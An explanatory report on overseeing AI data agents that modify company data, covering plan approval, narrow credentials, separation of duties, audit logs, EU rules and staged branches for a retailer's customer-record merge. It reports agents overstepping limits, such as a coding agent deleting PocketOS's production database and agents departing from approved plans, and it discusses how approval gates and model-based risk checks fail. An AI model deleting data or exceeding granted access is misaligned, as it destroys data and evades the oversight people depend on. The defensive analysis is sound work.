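Whether the agent waits for approval depends largely on the prompt. Google tells users to write that they want to review and approve the plan before the agent creates anything. The agent may also offer a plan itself if the request is too ambiguous, but users who leave out this instruction can't count on that. Google also suggests that users can approve the plan in advance in the prompt and have the agent carry it out immediately, because writing a plan often leads to better work. That may well be true, but advance approval provides no oversight because nobody reads the plan before the agent acts on it.

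The agent then drafts the pipeline as a graph. Google Cloud's *Use the Data Engineering Agent to build and modify data pipelines* explains that a reviewer can click each node to read its query, open a second tab to preview the input and output tables, and run the node with or without the steps it depends on. Clicking Apply accepts the draft, but a person still has to run the pipeline, so the retailer has one more chance to stop a bad merge.

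In Dataform, Google's tool for managing pipeline code as files, the agent instead writes a new pipeline straight into the user's workspace files, and the reviewer reads the changes afterwards. The company's tables haven't changed at that point, but there is no Apply button to make a busy user pause.

For the retailer, the merge would be the hardest step to review. The preview works only for tables, declared data sources and queries that the code marks as having an output. If the agent writes the merge as a statement without that mark, the node has no preview, and the manager has to judge the riskiest step from its SQL. A list of files to modify doesn't help much, so the manager would have to ask the agent to add the tables, the matching rule and the expected number of records to its plan.

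### RUBICON's short queries

Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues (2026), in *RUBICON*, argue that a company shouldn't leave the whole plan to a language model in the first place. In their system, a person specifies the source and the columns in a small language called AQL, and the model interprets only the condition. A request for the retailer's orders could look like this:

```
FIND order_id, customer_id, amount
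FROM Warehouse.Orders
WHERE completed last quarter and not returned
```

An expert can replace the last line with exact column names and values, so the model has less to interpret. A second FIND, connected by JOIN, brings in another source, and SAVE names a result for later use.

RUBICON can run such commands one at a time or as a batch. In interactive mode, the user runs one command and inspects the resulting table before deciding on the next. If the list of orders includes pending ones, the manager can correct the condition before anything else depends on it. In compiled mode, the system runs the whole sequence as a single plan. This suits work that somebody has already checked, but it doesn't pause for a person to notice a bad intermediate table. The retailer might go step by step for a new report and compile the commands once they have produced correct figures for a quarter or two.

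RUBICON correctly answered all seven test questions, each of which required two sources, while ordinary agents using the same model, GPT-5.2, answered none correctly when given only the question. RUBICON's developers wrote this tiny test and included no outside users, so it can't establish that people review AQL better than prose. AQL is a language for retrieving data, so it could cover the search for duplicates and the revenue figures, but the merge and the email would need another format.

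### Do people notice a bad plan?

The main objection to plan approval is that language models write fluent, orderly plans, and people may trust a plan because it reads well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. They worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking flights. Three of the agent's six initial plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans and the rest could not, and about half of each group could check and correct the agent's actions one by one.

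The clearest results come from the 127 people who had to take the plans as written. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted the flawed plans about 13% of the time and the sound plans about as often. Reviewers like that add cost and delay without helping the company identify bad plans.

Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably improve results. It helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step although it could take only one action per step. None of the runs with the original plan succeeded, compared with 10% to 13% of the runs in which people could edit it. But editing lowered the average quality of four other plans, including all three that had been sound. In the decision rule for approvals, this is the harm from rejecting good work, and it may be greater for plans than for single actions because a reviewer can rewrite a plan instead of just refusing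 it.

The trust figures are somewhat unfair to the participants, though, because they had to judge whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome, while experts rated the plan's text. The experts found fault with the credit-card plan, but the agent still reached the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting that plan was reasonable. The study also used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022–23, and none of its tasks involved company data.

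*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three AI tools for data analysis. Eighteen people each solved six problems, two with each tool. The first tool was an ordinary chat assistant. The second showed editable assumptions and code one step at a time, and the third showed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. People felt more in control with the two editable tools than with the chat assistant and found them easier to correct, but their success rates and times were about the same with all three.

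In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants declared a task finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 times with the full plan and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with so few participants, the study can't rule out that working step by step prevents a meaningful share of these errors.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues observed that column statistics shown next to the tool's assumptions helped one participant find a mistake. The task was to list popular dramas with a single genre. The participant saw in the statistics that some genres were labelled "Unknown" and changed the assumption at once. A plan with only the step "select dramas with one genre" would have looked fine. Similarly, the retailer's manager is more likely to catch a bad matching rule if a few of the matched customers appear beside it. Some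 participants in the study avoided correcting early assumptions because doing so made the tool regenerate everything below and discard their later edits.

Plan review can still be useful, but these results suggest that a manager's approval of a well-written plan doesn't prove the plan is right. Plans from current models probably contain fewer mistakes, although the remaining ones may be harder to see.

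### When the work departs from the plan

Even a correct plan doesn't guarantee correct work. He et al. found that the agent got a wrong result in 235 (33%) of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. In 49% of these failures it used a wrong value, such as a date or an amount, and in another 49% it failed to produce a valid action. It rarely picked the wrong kind of action. A data copilot that used a wrong value could run the planned merge on the planned table but match rows on the wrong column.

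The travel task had a sound plan, yet only 6% of fully automatic runs succeeded, mostly because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When people could check each action, the success rate rose to 23%, but most of them still let the wrong itinerary through.

Agents can also ignore explicit instructions about where to look. Wenz and colleagues gave two ordinary agent systems a written plan that named both sources for each of seven questions. A single agent used the right sources for five questions but answered none correctly. A system with several agents used the right sources every time but answered only two questions correctly, because it had to combine passages of prose instead of joining tables. Seven questions are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but the problem clearly persists in models newer than GPT-3.5.

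The retailer should therefore keep separate approvals for the merge and the email, even after the manager has approved the plan. The orchestrator should also compare each tool call with the plan before running it. Asking about every difference would bring back the flood of requests that makes reviewers careless, so a sensible rule is to ask only when a difference affects something the manager agreed to: which data changes, what the figures mean, who receives them, or how the copilot checks them.

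| Departure from the plan | New approval? |
|---|---|
| The copilot retries a failed query, or rewrites it to run faster with the same tables and definitions | No |
| The rule matches 42,600 records, and the manager approved anything from 40,000 to 45,000 | No |
| The rule matches 61,000 records, or only 3,000 | Yes |
| The copilot changes the matching rule or the definition of revenue, even if the totals barely move | Yes |
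| It needs to change a table that isn't in the plan | Yes |
| It wants to read more sensitive data, such as staff salaries | Yes |
| It adds a recipient, or the mailing list has gained a member | Yes |
| It skips a check, or sends the email before the revenue check | Yes |

The range in the second row matters because new customers register between the approval and the merge, so a plan that allowed exactly 42,000 records would need a new approval almost every time. The range also needs a lower limit, because a rule that suddenly matches only 3,000 records has probably stopped working.

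Software can make most of these comparisons if the plan stores tables, limits and recipients as separate fields rather than in a paragraph. Changes of meaning are harder for it to detect. Suppose the plan defines revenue as completed orders minus returns, but the copilot's SQL drops the whole order whenever a customer returns one item. The table names and recipients match the plan, and the before-and-after check passes because both totals contain the same mistake. To catch it, someone has to read the query or compare the total with the accounts.

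The comparison also has to come before the change. If the copilot first counts the matches with a read-only query and finds 61,000, the manager can reject the rule before any records are merged, instead of having to decide afterward whether to undo the merge.

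## Setting access rights, approvers and records

Even the read-only query that counts matching customers needs permission to read the customer table. The warehouse checks the permissions of the identity the copilot logs in with, which the retailer chooses during setup. The retailer also has to choose who may approve a merge and what to keep as proof of the approval. Access rights come first because they limit the damage when an approver makes a mistake.

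### Whose permissions the agent uses

A copilot can query data with the rights of the person who made the request, through a shared service account (a login that belongs to software), or with a temporary credential for a single job. The same query can return different data under each. Suppose the manager of the retailer's northern stores asks for the hundred customers who spent the most last quarter, with their email addresses. The copilot writes a query that joins the customer and orders tables, and the warehouse applies up to three checks. Table permissions determine whether the identity running the query can read both tables. A row filter then leaves out rows it may not see, and a column mask hides or replaces values in sensitive columns.

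| | Northern manager's own rights | Shared service account | Temporary credential for this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Customers, orders and staff rotas | Every table, including payroll | Customers and orders |
| Rows | 300,000 northern customers | All 1,200,000 customers | 300,000 northern customers |
| Columns | Names, with emails masked | Names and emails | Names, with emails masked |
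| Changes | Can edit the rotas | Can change or delete any table | None |
| Name in the query log | The manager | The service account | The manager and the copilot |

If the agent uses the service account, the manager gets a list they couldn't have produced themselves, and the log doesn't show who asked for it. Using the manager's own rights avoids both problems but also lets the agent edit staff rotas, which the request doesn't require. The temporary credential leaves out that right. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving software only the rights its current job needs.

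Databricks' Genie Agents, which answer business users' questions, use the requester's rights. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, a query runs on computing power that the agent's author provides, but the warehouse checks data access against the end user's identity and applies row filters and column masks. *Create and manage a Genie Agent* explains that an agent uses only the sources its author has attached. A user with broad rights therefore doesn't give the agent access to everything they can see.

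The protection can disappear when people use the same agent through another product. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces* describes two ways to connect a Genie Agent to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots. The chatbot can pass on each user's credentials, or it can run every query as the person who built it. The second option may let users see data they have no right to see. For example, the northern manager could use a chatbot in Microsoft Teams to see all the southern customers that Databricks hides.

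Permissions also stop protecting data once it leaves the warehouse. In November 2026, Databricks introduced slide decks and other visual pages that store a snapshot of their data. Anyone who can open a page can see its data, even without access to the source tables, according to Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026). The retailer's emailed report works the same way, which is one reason to check its recipients separately.

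Using the requester's rights can also cause silent errors. A row filter doesn't produce an error message, so if the northern manager asks for the company's revenue, the copilot may return a plausible total that covers only the north. Masks can do worse damage in a merge. If a mask replaces every email address with the same row of asterisks, a rule that matches on name and email will treat any two customers called John Smith as one person. The merge therefore needs to read data that the northern manager isn't allowed to see. The retailer can provide a credential that reads the unmasked columns just for this job, while the copilot shows the manager only counts and permitted examples.

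Salapa (2026), in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises*, proposes a way to issue such credentials. A gateway between the agent and the company's systems confirms who is asking, checks which systems that person may use, and exchanges their identity for a narrow token. The gateway's software attaches the token to each call, so the model never sees it. The token limits which system the agent can reach, but nothing in the design restricts which calls it makes there. The agent marks its own calls as risky or safe, and only those it marks as risky go to review. If it wrongly marks a deletion as safe, only the system's own permissions can still block it. The design is based on consulting work and has no published failure rates. For the merge, the retailer should go further and issue a token that expires after about an hour and only allows the agent to read and update the customer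 and orders tables and delete duplicates in them.

### Why approval can't fix a broad credential

Approval covers only the actions that wait for a person's decision, and most companies let an agent read data without approval. If the agent's service account can read payroll, the agent can put salaries into an answer without anyone's approval.

Even at an approval gate, the approver sees one statement and has to notice that it is harmful. In Anthropic's test of a coding agent, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, about 86 of every 100 attempts to delete the orders table would get through. If the credential doesn't include the right to delete tables, the warehouse blocks all 100, including any the agent tried without asking for approval. An overly broad credential was one reason a coding agent was able to delete the production database of PocketOS, a software company.

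A narrow credential can't prevent a bad merge of customer records, because the copilot needs the right to change those records to merge customers at all, and the warehouse has no way to check whether the matching rule is sound. The retailer therefore needs an approver to judge the rule. The credential is still necessary because it keeps a wrongly approved rule from affecting payroll.

### Checking what a query is for

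A table permission doesn't restrict what someone does with the data. A marketing analyst may have a good reason to study customer records but not to turn them into a mailing list. In *Data Product MCP*, Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares each query with an approved purpose. It works with data products, which are datasets with a named owner, documentation and a contract that sets out how others may use them. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

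In the first of three demonstrations, a user asks who the company's top customers are. The agent searches the catalogue for "customer sales revenue", finds nothing, and tries "customer". It reads the contract for the customer data and learns that the user doesn't have access. It works out a purpose from the user's question and files an access request. The dataset's owner decides on requests personally, so the agent has to stop. In the second demonstration, the data is support tickets that the company doesn't consider sensitive, and the system grants and logs access immediately.

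Before running a query, the system confirms that the user's access is still active. A language model called Governance AI then compares the query and its purpose with the contract and the company's policies. If there is a conflict, the system blocks the query before it reaches the warehouse. In the third demonstration, a user who has access asks for a file of top customers for a luxury email campaign, and the system blocks the query because the contract doesn't allow marketing.

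This should stop people who don't know the contract's terms, and they may well be the more common problem. It does much less against someone who hides their purpose. The same user could ask for the top customers "for the quarterly review", save the answer and start the campaign anyway. The log would at least contain a false statement of purpose, which an investigator could use later.

Another weakness is that a language model makes the final check. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying on a model to rate an action's risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent. An attacker's text could lead the model to rate a dangerous action as harmless. AWS recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's rating as an optional addition. Tonnarelli and colleagues describe turning contract terms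 into code that blocks queries, but their account of the query tool mentions only the access check and the Governance AI review. A retailer could put its clearest terms into fixed rules, such as a ban on exporting email addresses, and use the model for purposes that are harder to define.

The evidence that the system works is thin. Tonnarelli and colleagues showed the three demonstrations at an industry conference and in a webinar, and 16 volunteers then answered a survey. Most were managers, data architects or executives, and two were academic researchers. They liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language and having governance built in. Ten would accept only small, rare errors in live use, three wanted almost none, two would accept some errors with human review, and one wasn't sure. Several worried about security, including letting language models make security decisions, and wanted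 separate identities for people and AI.

The respondents gave informed first impressions of a demonstration and didn't test the system on their own data. The study also doesn't report how many forbidden queries Governance AI blocks or how many legitimate ones it blocks by mistake. It therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that the system makes analysis easier "without weakening governance". A more useful test would run a few hundred permitted and forbidden queries through the check, including some with false or vague purposes.

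### Who should approve

Genie Code and CoCo show their approval requests to the person using them, so the requester is also the approver. This is convenient, and the requester knows best what the request meant. But a manager in a hurry for a revenue report may approve a request without knowing that customer service uses the same records to handle complaints.

| Approver | Main strength | Main weakness | Use for |
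|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Knows what they meant | Wants the work finished, and may not know who else uses the data | The plan, and changes to their own tables |
| Data owner | Knows who depends on the data and on what terms | May refuse too readily, since they carry the risk and get little of the benefit | Access, and changes to shared tables |
| Independent reviewer | Has no stake in the deadline or the data | Needs time to learn the context | Changes that are costly or impossible to undo |

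Accountants have long used a principle called separation of duties, under which no one can both start and approve a consequential transaction. The clerk who enters a supplier's invoice, for example, can't also release the payment. For the retailer's merge, the manager could make the request and approve the definitions in the plan. The head of customer service, who owns the customer records, would approve the matching rule. A data engineer who didn't help write the SQL would check it and the before-and-after revenue test. The orchestrator would issue the merge credential only after both had approved. None of these people should be able to change the list of approvers or edit the log.

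The agent belongs on the requester's side because it carries out the requester's wishes. Salapa's design sends risky calls to a fresh copy of the same agent before any person sees them. The fresh copy starts without the reasoning that led to the call, so it may catch an instruction the original missed. But it can also miss the same problems as the original, so it shouldn't count as the independent reviewer.

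A second human reviewer is worthwhile only when the possible loss is large. The merge discussed earlier has a 2% chance of an error that would lose $15,000, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents about $41 in expected losses. A second, equally good reviewer prevents another $35, well above the $6.96 that a review costs. For the email, where an error would lose $3,000, the second review prevents about $7, so it roughly breaks even. These estimates hold only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If the approval request doesn't show the error, both will miss it.

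AWS suggests similar tiers, with one reviewer for low-risk writes and stricter approval, possibly by several reviewers, for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. Companies have to apply such tiers to the whole job rather than to each batch. If the retailer required the data owner's approval only for merges of more than 10,000 records, an agent could merge 42,000 without it by splitting them into five batches of 8,400.

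The tools for the two kinds of approver also differ. Amazon's agent service can return a proposed action to the application for the user to approve or reject. For a separate reviewer, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses and sends the request to an approval application. Each approver needs a deputy. If the head of customer service is on holiday and the request falls back to the manager, the separation of duties is lost. When an approver is unavailable, AWS recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or a more senior manager, or blocking the action.

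Standing approvals need the same care as access rights because they work the same way. AWS advises companies to tie each one to a specific command, pattern of values or resource, to make it revocable, and to either exclude high-risk actions or ask for confirmation again at set intervals. For example, the retailer could approve the nightly rebuild of the revenue table with the current query, rather than "all SQL on the revenue table", which would also allow the table to be deleted.

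### What the record should hold

Six months after the merge, a customer complains that the retailer has been sending their order history to a stranger. Someone now has to find out whether the rule was bad, whether the approver missed a warning, or whether the copilot ran something other than what the approver saw. This needs a record of the whole sequence:

| Item | Entry for the merge |
|---|---|
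| Request | The manager's exact words, name and role |
| Plan | The approved version, with the matching rule and the range of 40,000 to 45,000 records |
| Exact action | The full SQL statement, the tables it changes and the credential it uses |
| Evidence shown | The count, the sample pairs and the test result that were on the approver's screen |
| Approver | The head of customer service, with the decision and any comment |
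| Time | Request sent at 8:02, approved at 8:09 |
| What ran | The statement as executed, its start and end times, 42,180 records merged, and the revenue check |

Companies are most likely to leave out the evidence the approver saw, although it determines what they should fix. If the sample pairs included a father and son with the same name and email address, the approver missed a visible problem. If the request showed only a count, the approver could not have seen it, and the retailer should redesign the request. AWS recommends saving the full context of a decision before notifying the reviewer, which also prevents the evidence from changing between the review and the investigation.

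AWS also recommends logging when the reviewer received the request and when they responded. A single approval after four seconds is weak evidence of a careless review, since the reviewer may have studied the plan beforehand. But someone who approves every merge within four seconds probably isn't reviewing them.

Records should list the approved SQL and the executed SQL separately, and software should compare them to detect any changes the agent made after approval. It also helps to save the version of the instructions and definitions that the copilot used, because someone may edit them later. Salapa applies this idea to company documents by keeping every version and logging which one the agent read, so an auditor can see the exact text behind a decision.

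### What managers can see in Databricks

Vendors' monitoring pages cover only part of this record. On Databricks' community forum, simmitil reported in *Genie Agent Mode Visibility vs Standard Mode Monitoring* that managers of a Genie Agent could review ordinary chats but not the answers from agent mode, which runs several queries and writes a report. A Databricks employee replied that these answers might contain data the manager had no right to see, and recommended conversation sharing, then a beta feature.

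The limit is now much smaller. Databricks made conversation sharing generally available on 30 July 2026. According to Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*, managers can open new conversations in full by default. If a user makes a conversation private, managers see only the prompts. Conversations from before the feature was switched on stay private. Microsoft's *Test and monitor a Genie Space* still describes the feature as a beta, so customers on Microsoft's cloud should check their own settings. However, a manager who opens someone else's conversation may see customer data that they don't have permission to view directly in the warehouse.

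The conversation list is a poor audit record, even when fully visible, because a manager can permanently delete any conversation for all users. The Databricks audit logs are a better source, and administrators can query them for activity in Genie Agents. The separate query history shows which user each query ran for. Since 5 November, companies have also been able to export detailed traces from Genie Code and Genie One, the general assistant, to a table. This export is in beta, and by default only the table's owner can query the table. The retailer would have to record the business reason for its merge and the sample pairs that the head of customer service saw itself, because none of these logs would include them.

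### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. Most internal reporting, including the quarterly revenue report, falls outside its high-risk category, and so does merging duplicate customer records. The high-risk list in Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. If the retailer used the same copilot to evaluate shop staff and decide whom to promote or dismiss, that use would be on the list. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the duties of the system's provider, which are much more extensive than a user's.

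Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and employers must inform affected workers before using the system. Neither article generally requires approval before every action. It can be enough for a person to monitor the system ("on the loop"), provided they can actually intervene.

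These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that other parts of the Act already apply.

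The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers the retailer's customer records whether or not the copilot is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

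A revenue total isn't a decision about a person, so Article 22 doesn't normally affect reporting. But the merge could matter indirectly if it combines the records of two customers, one of whom has an unpaid debt, and the retailer's software then automatically refuses credit to the other. That refusal probably falls under Article 22, although nobody thought of the merge as a decision about credit. Having an employee click Approve on every refusal wouldn't solve the problem, because guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

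## Staging changes so they can be checked and undone

The head of customer service can judge a matching rule better after seeing what it does to the customer table. The copilot can run the whole merge on a separate copy of the data and leave the live tables alone until someone approves the result. Engineers call this staging. It also makes mistakes easier to undo, because the team can delete a bad copy instead of repairing live customer records.

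### Working away from live data

The simplest method is a dry run, in which the copilot works out what a change would do without making it. For example, it can count the records that match the rule. The count can't show that some orders will lose their customer, because the step that moves the orders hasn't run.

Every step can run in a clone. Copying a large table in full is slow, so many databases create a clone that shares the original's stored data and saves only later changes. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a table from a 100 GB test database. The full copy took about 115 seconds and 34 GB of storage, while the clone took 0.2 seconds and about 300 KB. But they note that Snowflake and some other databases with such clones can't list the rows that differ between a clone and the original, or merge the two, so an engineer has to write SQL for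 both tasks.

Data branches add these abilities by working like Git, a system programmers use to track versions of code. A branch starts from a known version of the data and is edited separately, a "diff" lists the differences, and a final step brings accepted changes into the live version. Git users call that step merging, but calling it "publishing" avoids confusion with merging customer records. Git4Data listed 10,000 changed rows in 0.4 seconds and 100,000 in 1.7 seconds, while ordinary SQL took about seven minutes for each.

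Pull requests and draft pipelines, such as those Google's BigQuery agent writes, stage the code instead. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague reviews before it takes effect. Staging code covers only part of the risk in data work. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* that a query may work on test data and fail on live data, and that a pipeline that failed yesterday may succeed today with the same code. Someone reviewing a pull request for the merge would see the matching rule but not the father and son whose records it combines.

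### Write, audit, publish

Data engineers often use a pattern called write, audit, publish. A copilot using this pattern writes its changes to a branch, software and people check them there, and one operation then makes them live. Apache Iceberg, a common format for large tables, supports this directly. In an example from its documentation, an engineer creates a branch that lasts seven days, adds rows to it, checks their quality, and moves the live table forward to the branch's latest version.

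Iceberg's guarantees cover one table at a time, but the retailer's merge changes customers, orders and revenue. If the job fails after updating the first table, reports will combine new customers with old orders. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) describes how Bauplan, a data platform company where two of its authors work, prevents this. Each pipeline run writes all its tables to its own temporary branch, and Bauplan publishes them together only if the run succeeds. In the version Sheng and colleagues describe, the tables must also pass the user's tests.

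According to *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Snowflake and Databricks offer no equivalent for pipelines that mix programming languages. Bauplan competes with both. If the merge uses only SQL, the retailer may instead be able to use an ordinary database transaction, which applies either all of a group of statements or none.

The agent also shouldn't be able to publish its own work. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, recommend removing its permission to write to the live branch, so a person has to review the result. They also have the data's owner write a verifier, a small program that inspects the branch and returns yes or no. In their demonstration, agents tried to repair a pipeline that incompatible software packages had broken. Some models failed, but none disrupted the live data. One simulated fault is weak evidence of how often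 agents can repair pipelines, but the protection is more convincing because it depends on permissions rather than the model's skill.

An agent can still do a useful first check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a file system that stages an agent's changes and shows them to the agent after each command. In a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a routine command secretly did damage in each of 11 tasks. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3 it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, for example when a deployment script deleted the source code. The user could still reject the changes in those cases. An agent merging customer records would probably miss a bad merge too, since it expects thousands of records to disappear.

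Branches can also create new problems. Sheng and colleagues found one in Bauplan's design by using a program that searches for states that break the design's rules. In this case, a run fails halfway, and its branch stays open so that engineers can investigate. Another agent then starts a new branch from the failed one, completes its own work and publishes everything, including the half-finished tables. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from reusing the steps that had worked. That would matter little to the retailer, which runs one merge a quarter and can start again from live data each time.

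### The retailer's merge on a branch

At two in the morning, the copilot creates a branch from the live data and saves a version named "before merge". On the branch, it moves the orders, removes the duplicates and rebuilds the revenue table. Its credential lets it write to the branch but not to the live tables.

The rule matches 42,180 records, which appear to belong to 20,700 customers. Of these customers, 19,920 have two records and 780 have three. Keeping one record per customer removes the other 21,480.

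| | Live data | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 1,200,000 | 1,178,520 | 1,178,520 |
| Orders | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Orders without a customer | 0 | 641 | 0 |
| Revenue for the quarter | $24,310,882.40 | $24,301,667.80 | $24,310,882.40 |

The row counts look right after the first attempt, but the SQL moved orders from only one duplicate per customer, so some customers with three records lost orders. Revenue fell by $9,214.60, or 0.04%, well below the plan's 5% limit. But the before-and-after revenue test allows no difference, so it blocks publication. The copilot corrects the SQL, deletes the branch and starts again from the live data.

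At 8:02, the head of customer service receives the results and inspects 50 of the merged customers, chosen at random. None looks wrong, which is good evidence against a common error but weak evidence against a rare one. If 1% of the 20,700 merged customers were really two people, a sample of 50 would have only a 39% chance of including at least one. A sample of about 300 would raise that chance to 95%. The copilot can make a small sample more useful by adding suspicious cases, such as matched records with different dates of birth.

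Once the head of customer service and the data engineer have both approved, at 8:09, the orchestrator publishes all three tables in one operation. The copilot can request approval for the email only after that.

Suppose complaints at eleven show that the rule was wrong. Returning to "before merge" would erase every later order and address change. The retailer can avoid this if the copilot saved a list of each record it removed and each order it moved. An engineer can then restore the records and move those orders back without affecting the morning's other changes. Someone still has to sort out orders placed after the merge, because the list doesn't show which of two wrongly combined customers placed them.

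### When live data changes before approval

If 1,000 customers edit their records between two o'clock and 8:09, replacing the live table with the branch would silently erase all their edits, a danger that Gou and colleagues point out. Git4Data instead compares both versions with the one they started from. It keeps a change to a row if only one side made it, and reports a conflict if both sides changed the same row in different ways.

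If the edits are spread evenly, about 18 will affect records that the branch has removed. Git4Data offers three policies for such conflicts:

| Policy | What happens when a customer edits a removed duplicate |
|---|---|
| FAIL | Nothing goes live until someone resolves the conflict |
| SKIP | The duplicate stays, but its orders have moved to the other record |
| ACCEPT | The duplicate disappears, along with the customer's new address |

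FAIL is the right choice for the retailer. The edit may even have changed which record the copilot should keep, because the rule keeps the most recently updated one.

Some incompatible changes don't cause a conflict. Suppose a branch deletes a customer's row from the customers table, and that customer then places an order, which adds a row to the live orders table. The two changes affect different rows, so Git4Data would publish both and leave the order without a customer. Gou and colleagues list this kind of problem as unsolved.

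To avoid both problems, the retailer can briefly pause changes to the two tables after approval, rerun the approved SQL on a fresh branch, and repeat every test before publishing. The approval still holds if the new run stays within the approved plan. Most retailers could accept a pause of a few minutes, though perhaps not during a sale.

Published conflict rates give little guidance for the retailer. Bauplan sees about ten conflicts per 100,000 attempts to publish a branch, but its tables come from pipeline code, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change that code at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed 747 pairs of overlapping code changes and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% from different agents. The retailer has 18 expected conflicts a night, so it should see at least one almost every night.

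### Databases built for agents

According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at Neon, a database company, created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their work 50 times as often. For example, a copilot might try a dozen matching rules, each on its own branch, and compare the results.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six database systems handle branching during five kinds of agent work, including data cleaning. No system finished all five within two hours. Dolt, a database modelled on Git, created branches about 25 times as fast as Neon, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated.

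Newer systems seem to have reduced this trade-off. On a data-cleaning task from the same benchmark, Git4Data took about a minute and Dolt about 18 minutes, although Git4Data's developers ran that comparison. Bauplan creates 95% of its branches within about 80 milliseconds, even with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week.

The retailer needs only a branch or two for its quarterly merge, so nearly any of these systems would work. Speed matters more when agents explore many alternatives, but then someone has to choose among them. Sheng and colleagues expect checking to become the bottleneck. Automatic tests can help by discarding bad branches before a person reviews the rest.

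### Recovering lost or damaged data

Staging doesn't protect data from an agent that bypasses it, or from an error that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where they could tell, the harm was permanent. A company can prepare for such cases in three ways:

| Safeguard | Best for | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
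| Earlier table versions | A bad merge that someone notices soon | Storage for old rows until the version expires | Errors found after that, and correct edits made since |
| Backups stored apart from the data | Loss of a whole database or account | A second full copy, and often hours to restore it | Changes since the last backup |
| Delayed deletion | A dropped table or database | Storage during the waiting period | Wrong values, and rows deleted inside a table |

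Restoring an earlier version is the best way to undo the retailer's merge. A database may keep its automatic history for only a day or so, and an error in a quarterly report can take three months to surface, so the retailer should keep the "before merge" version until the next quarter's report is done. However, if a customer asks the retailer to erase their data, the old version will still contain it.

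Delayed deletion works only if it covers every way of deleting something. Railway, a cloud hosting company, let users of its website undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent by software took effect immediately. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database with such a request. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

Backups can fail in a similar way. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the same request made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable. Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, recovered the data. The retailer should keep its own backups in an account that the copilot's credential can't reach.

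A 48-hour delay is also too short to cover a weekend. If an agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening, the deletion becomes final before anyone returns on Monday. Recovery may fail even within the 48 hours. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer reported that they reconnected a deleted storage volume but still couldn't read it. The retailer should practise restoring a test table before it relies on any of these safeguards.

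### What staging can't undo

Restoring a table doesn't recall an email, but the copilot can prepare the email and hold it until everything else has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs reversible actions immediately but holds emails and money transfers until the whole job is ready to be made final. In a test with 1,000 emails, the software blocked all 500 invalid ones and sent all 500 valid ones. This works only if someone labels each tool correctly. If the retailer labelled its email tool as reversible, the report would go out immediately.

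After a wrong email goes out, the retailer can only try to limit the harm, for example by sending a correction. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such a remedy is a separate action, which can fail and may not reverse every consequence. A correction sent to the finance list won't reach a bank that received the report from someone in finance.

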